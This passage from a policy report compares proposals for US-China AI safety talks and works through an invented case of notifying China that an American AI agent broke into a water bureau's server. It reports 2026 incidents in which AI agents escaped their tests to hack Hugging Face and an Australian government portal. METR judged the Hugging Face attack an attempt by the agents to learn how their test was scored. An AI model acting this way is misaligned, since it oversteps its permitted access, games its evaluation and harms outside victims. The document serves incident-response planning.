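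Xiao would start much smaller, with the relevant agencies naming emergency contact points that governments could turn into formal crisis mechanisms once the dialogue had matured. The two plans are compatible, because the contact points could be the first phase of the larger plan. Xiao's is more realistic for now, since neither government has publicly named even one office.

MacCarthy and Schonander care more about the kind of conversation and want an exchange without negotiation. Experts would explain how they test for a short list of dangers: help with hacking, help with making weapons, and failures such as faulty code that could damage critical infrastructure. They would also discuss how to keep models under control and make open-weight models more secure, but the Americans would not press China to stop publishing them. The talks would exclude chip controls and Chinese access to American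 models.

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) calls a similar idea "AI safety in parallel". Each government would act on safety in what it saw as its own interest, whatever the other did, and talks would help both do it better. He thinks the Americans could also learn from China's system of registering and testing models, but should not copy its censorship.

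Sheehan says that even if nobody has to act after such talks, officials can learn from them whether the other side understands a danger. A delegate who has run a test can explain why the first version failed, which someone who has only read a briefing paper probably couldn't do. But a well-prepared delegation could also describe tests that its country's companies seldom use, and Sheehan accepts that understanding doesn't guarantee action.

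Singer wants testing to come first because methods in both countries are still immature. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has run its own tests for extreme risks. According to Singer, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the results were similar to his company's, so the Americans would probably get something in return. The two sides could discuss how to organise red teams, but not the prompts those teams use to make models disclose sensitive data. AI companies would help officials recognise trade secrets and avoid revealing them.

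Singer would start with one of the areas that Bucknall and colleagues found difficult. Sheehan's rule of thumb is that a technique that makes a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable is probably worth sharing, even with an adversary. The principle is sensible, but nobody can measure safety or capability precisely enough to apply it in close cases. Officials would have to judge each technique separately, and they could keep to general methods when unsure, as Sheehan suggests.

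Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged the two governments to be more ambitious and discuss "pacing", which means moderating the speed of AI development so that safety research can keep up. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies had called for work on this in an open letter, which OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed. The center's paper, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), suggested that the Americans open with a technical briefing on an accident involving OpenAI's agents and let the Chinese ask questions. It also proposed an emergency line, a regular working group, a shared definition of a "genuine security threat" and a statement by the presidents.

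The argument for pacing is that incident notices arrive only after something has gone wrong, and a serious enough accident might leave no time to send one. But each government would need to know that the other had slowed down, and research on how to check this is at an early stage. Bessent said on 8 September that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit later that month produced no formal AI agreement.

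The think tank also wanted both countries to publish their research on alignment and control, meaning how to make models do what people intend and how to contain those that don't. Either country could publish its research without the other. The think tank's claim that these techniques give no lasting competitive advantage is doubtful, because customers will pay for a model that reliably follows instructions.

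| Proposal | Starts with | Leaves out or postpones |
|---|---|---|
| Godek and Elmgren | A standing dialogue on definitions and incidents | Military AI in the physical world, which existing defence channels would handle |
| Xiao | Emergency contact points | Formal crisis machinery |
| MacCarthy and Schonander | Expert exchanges on a few technical risks | Bargaining, red lines, chip controls |
| Sheehan | Each country's own safety work, helped by exchanges | Binding agreements |
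| Singer | Methods of testing for extreme risks | Specialist biology and sensitive prompting methods |
| Center for American Progress | An emergency line and talks on pacing | A treaty |

### The agent incidents of 2026

Accidents with AI agents are the best subject for a first agreement because officials can test a draft form against real cases. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that internal models had hacked outside organisations.

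OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated separately and reported on 26 August that it thought the agents had mainly been trying to learn how their test was scored.

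The victim therefore knew about the attack before the developer knew it was responsible, and an independent explanation took more than six weeks. Both companies were American and could call each other. A Chinese victim would have had a week to wonder whether the US government was behind the attack.

The Australian case took longer to report. An OpenAI model entered the government's health statistics portal on 18 June 2026, and Canberra received a report on 10 September, 12 weeks later. How bad that delay was depends partly on when the company found out, so a reporting rule needs to say whether the deadline runs from the intrusion or from its discovery. Counting from discovery is fairer, but it rewards a company that doesn't look hard for intrusions. To address this, the rule could also require developers to check their agents' network records at fixed intervals.

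Such a case might not qualify for a notice. Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* defines an incident as an event in which an AI system endangers life or property and makes "an urgent large-scale response" necessary. A quiet visit to a statistics portal does neither. The paper proposes three tiers of use, so a lesser event might still fit one of them, but its main definition looks too narrow for rival governments. A government that finds a foreign AI agent in its water system will worry about sabotage even if nothing is broken. Any unauthorised entry into the other country's government systems or critical infrastructure would be a better trigger, and the extra messages would keep the duty officers in practice.

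### A notification worked through

The following case and its deadlines are invented. An American company is testing an agent that should stay inside the company's network. The agent logs in to a server at a Chinese provincial water bureau and copies files on reservoir levels.

1. *Hour 0.* A company engineer notices traffic to an address in China. She cuts the agent's access, saves the logs and calls the duty manager.
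2. *Hour 3.* The manager telephones CAISI, the American testing centre. Its staff confirm who owns the address and decide that the event meets the agreed definition.
3. *Hour 6.* A duty officer at the State Department sends the first message to the contact point at the Chinese foreign ministry, with a copy to the Cyberspace Administration.
4. *Hour 7.* A Chinese duty officer confirms receipt and says who is handling the case. He doesn't have to comment on the message.
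5. *Hour 18.* The water bureau has compared the message with its own logs. The Chinese side replies that the times match and that nobody has found any altered settings, and asks about a second account that was active that night.
6. *Hour 24.* The Americans answer the question. They send daily updates until both sides consider the server safe, then a full written account within 30 days for a review meeting.

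Elmgren and Koh suggest these offices as one possible arrangement. The State Department already runs the American nuclear risk reduction centre, and CAISI knows the AI companies. Each side needs two offices because, as Asia Society found, neither government has a single body that can test models and has authority over national security. The Pentagon's existing line to the Chinese military would be too slow because a call requires 48 hours' notice.

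The first message fits on one page. It contains:

- the owner and network address of the server
- the times of the first and last known access, and the addresses the agent used
- what the company knows the agent did, and whether it has found any changes to the server
- the time at which the company cut off the agent
- the accounts that the bureau should lock immediately
- a statement that no US agency ordered the intrusion and that the cause is still unknown
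- the time of the next message and a number to call before then

The Americans leave out the model's parameters, its instructions, how it got out of the test, and anything that would show how US agencies monitor networks. The bureau can protect its server without any of this. The company seals the copied files, and the Americans say in their message that no American official has read them, although Beijing cannot check this.

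If the agent used an unknown flaw in the server's software, the problem is more awkward. The bureau needs protection from the flaw, but American water companies may run the same software. The Americans could tell the bureau at once which service to disconnect and send the details only to the software's makers, who would repair it for everybody. The bureau might lose the service for several weeks, but neither government would get a head start.

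If the water bureau notices first, the opening message will be a question from Beijing. Washington might be unable to answer quickly, because the company may not yet know the agent was its own. The rules should accept "we are still checking" as a reply for the first day, as long as it says when the next reply will come. Without that rule, Chinese officials could easily read an honest delay as a refusal.

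A government could also use the channel to pass off a deliberate intrusion as an accident. Elmgren and Koh want clearly hostile, state-attributed incidents to go through other channels, but in the first few hours nobody may know which kind of incident it is. The recipient can test the message by checking whether the agent is still active after the stated cut-off time. If it is, the message was wrong or dishonest.

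The weakest step is the telephone call at hour 3. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. Trump's new "Super Intelligence Force" is developing ways to report them, but it is not a regulator. CAISI might also struggle to keep an expert on duty every night, because its annual budget is about $15 million, compared with nearly $90 million for its British counterpart.

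If a Chinese agent entered an American hospital's network, the messages would go the other way and a different step might fail. Chinese officials have more power to make a company answer, but Lee and Hedlin note that several agencies share oversight of AI. The duty officer might spend the first six hours finding out which agency could approve the message.

### An order of work

The two sides should first agree on contact points, a form and a definition, because every later warning depends on them. They could then rehearse their response to a fictional intrusion, as their cybercrime officials did in 2016. This would test, for example, whether anyone at the Cyberspace Administration can interpret a message that reaches the foreign ministry at three in the morning.

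Misuse by terrorists and criminals would be a good second subject. Officials could describe a few acts that both governments want to prevent, starting with help in making chemical and biological weapons, and compare in general terms how they test AI models for these risks. They could also share patterns of attempted misuse once they agree to leave out names.

More detailed exchanges on testing should wait until each side has learned what the other considers secret. Cooperation on software flaws could start earlier if limited to flaws the software's makers were ready to repair. Lists of forbidden cyber operations should come much later, because they would restrict the governments' own hackers, over whom the technical staff have no authority.

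This order may be too slow. Sheehan concedes that modest talks might not be enough if the technology advances quickly, and the Center for American Progress thinks safety researchers already lack time more than anything else. Trump and Xi could discuss pacing at the same time, through people who report to them directly. The two governments could set up the contact points without waiting for the outcome, since an agent can enter the wrong server whether or not its developers have agreed to slow down.
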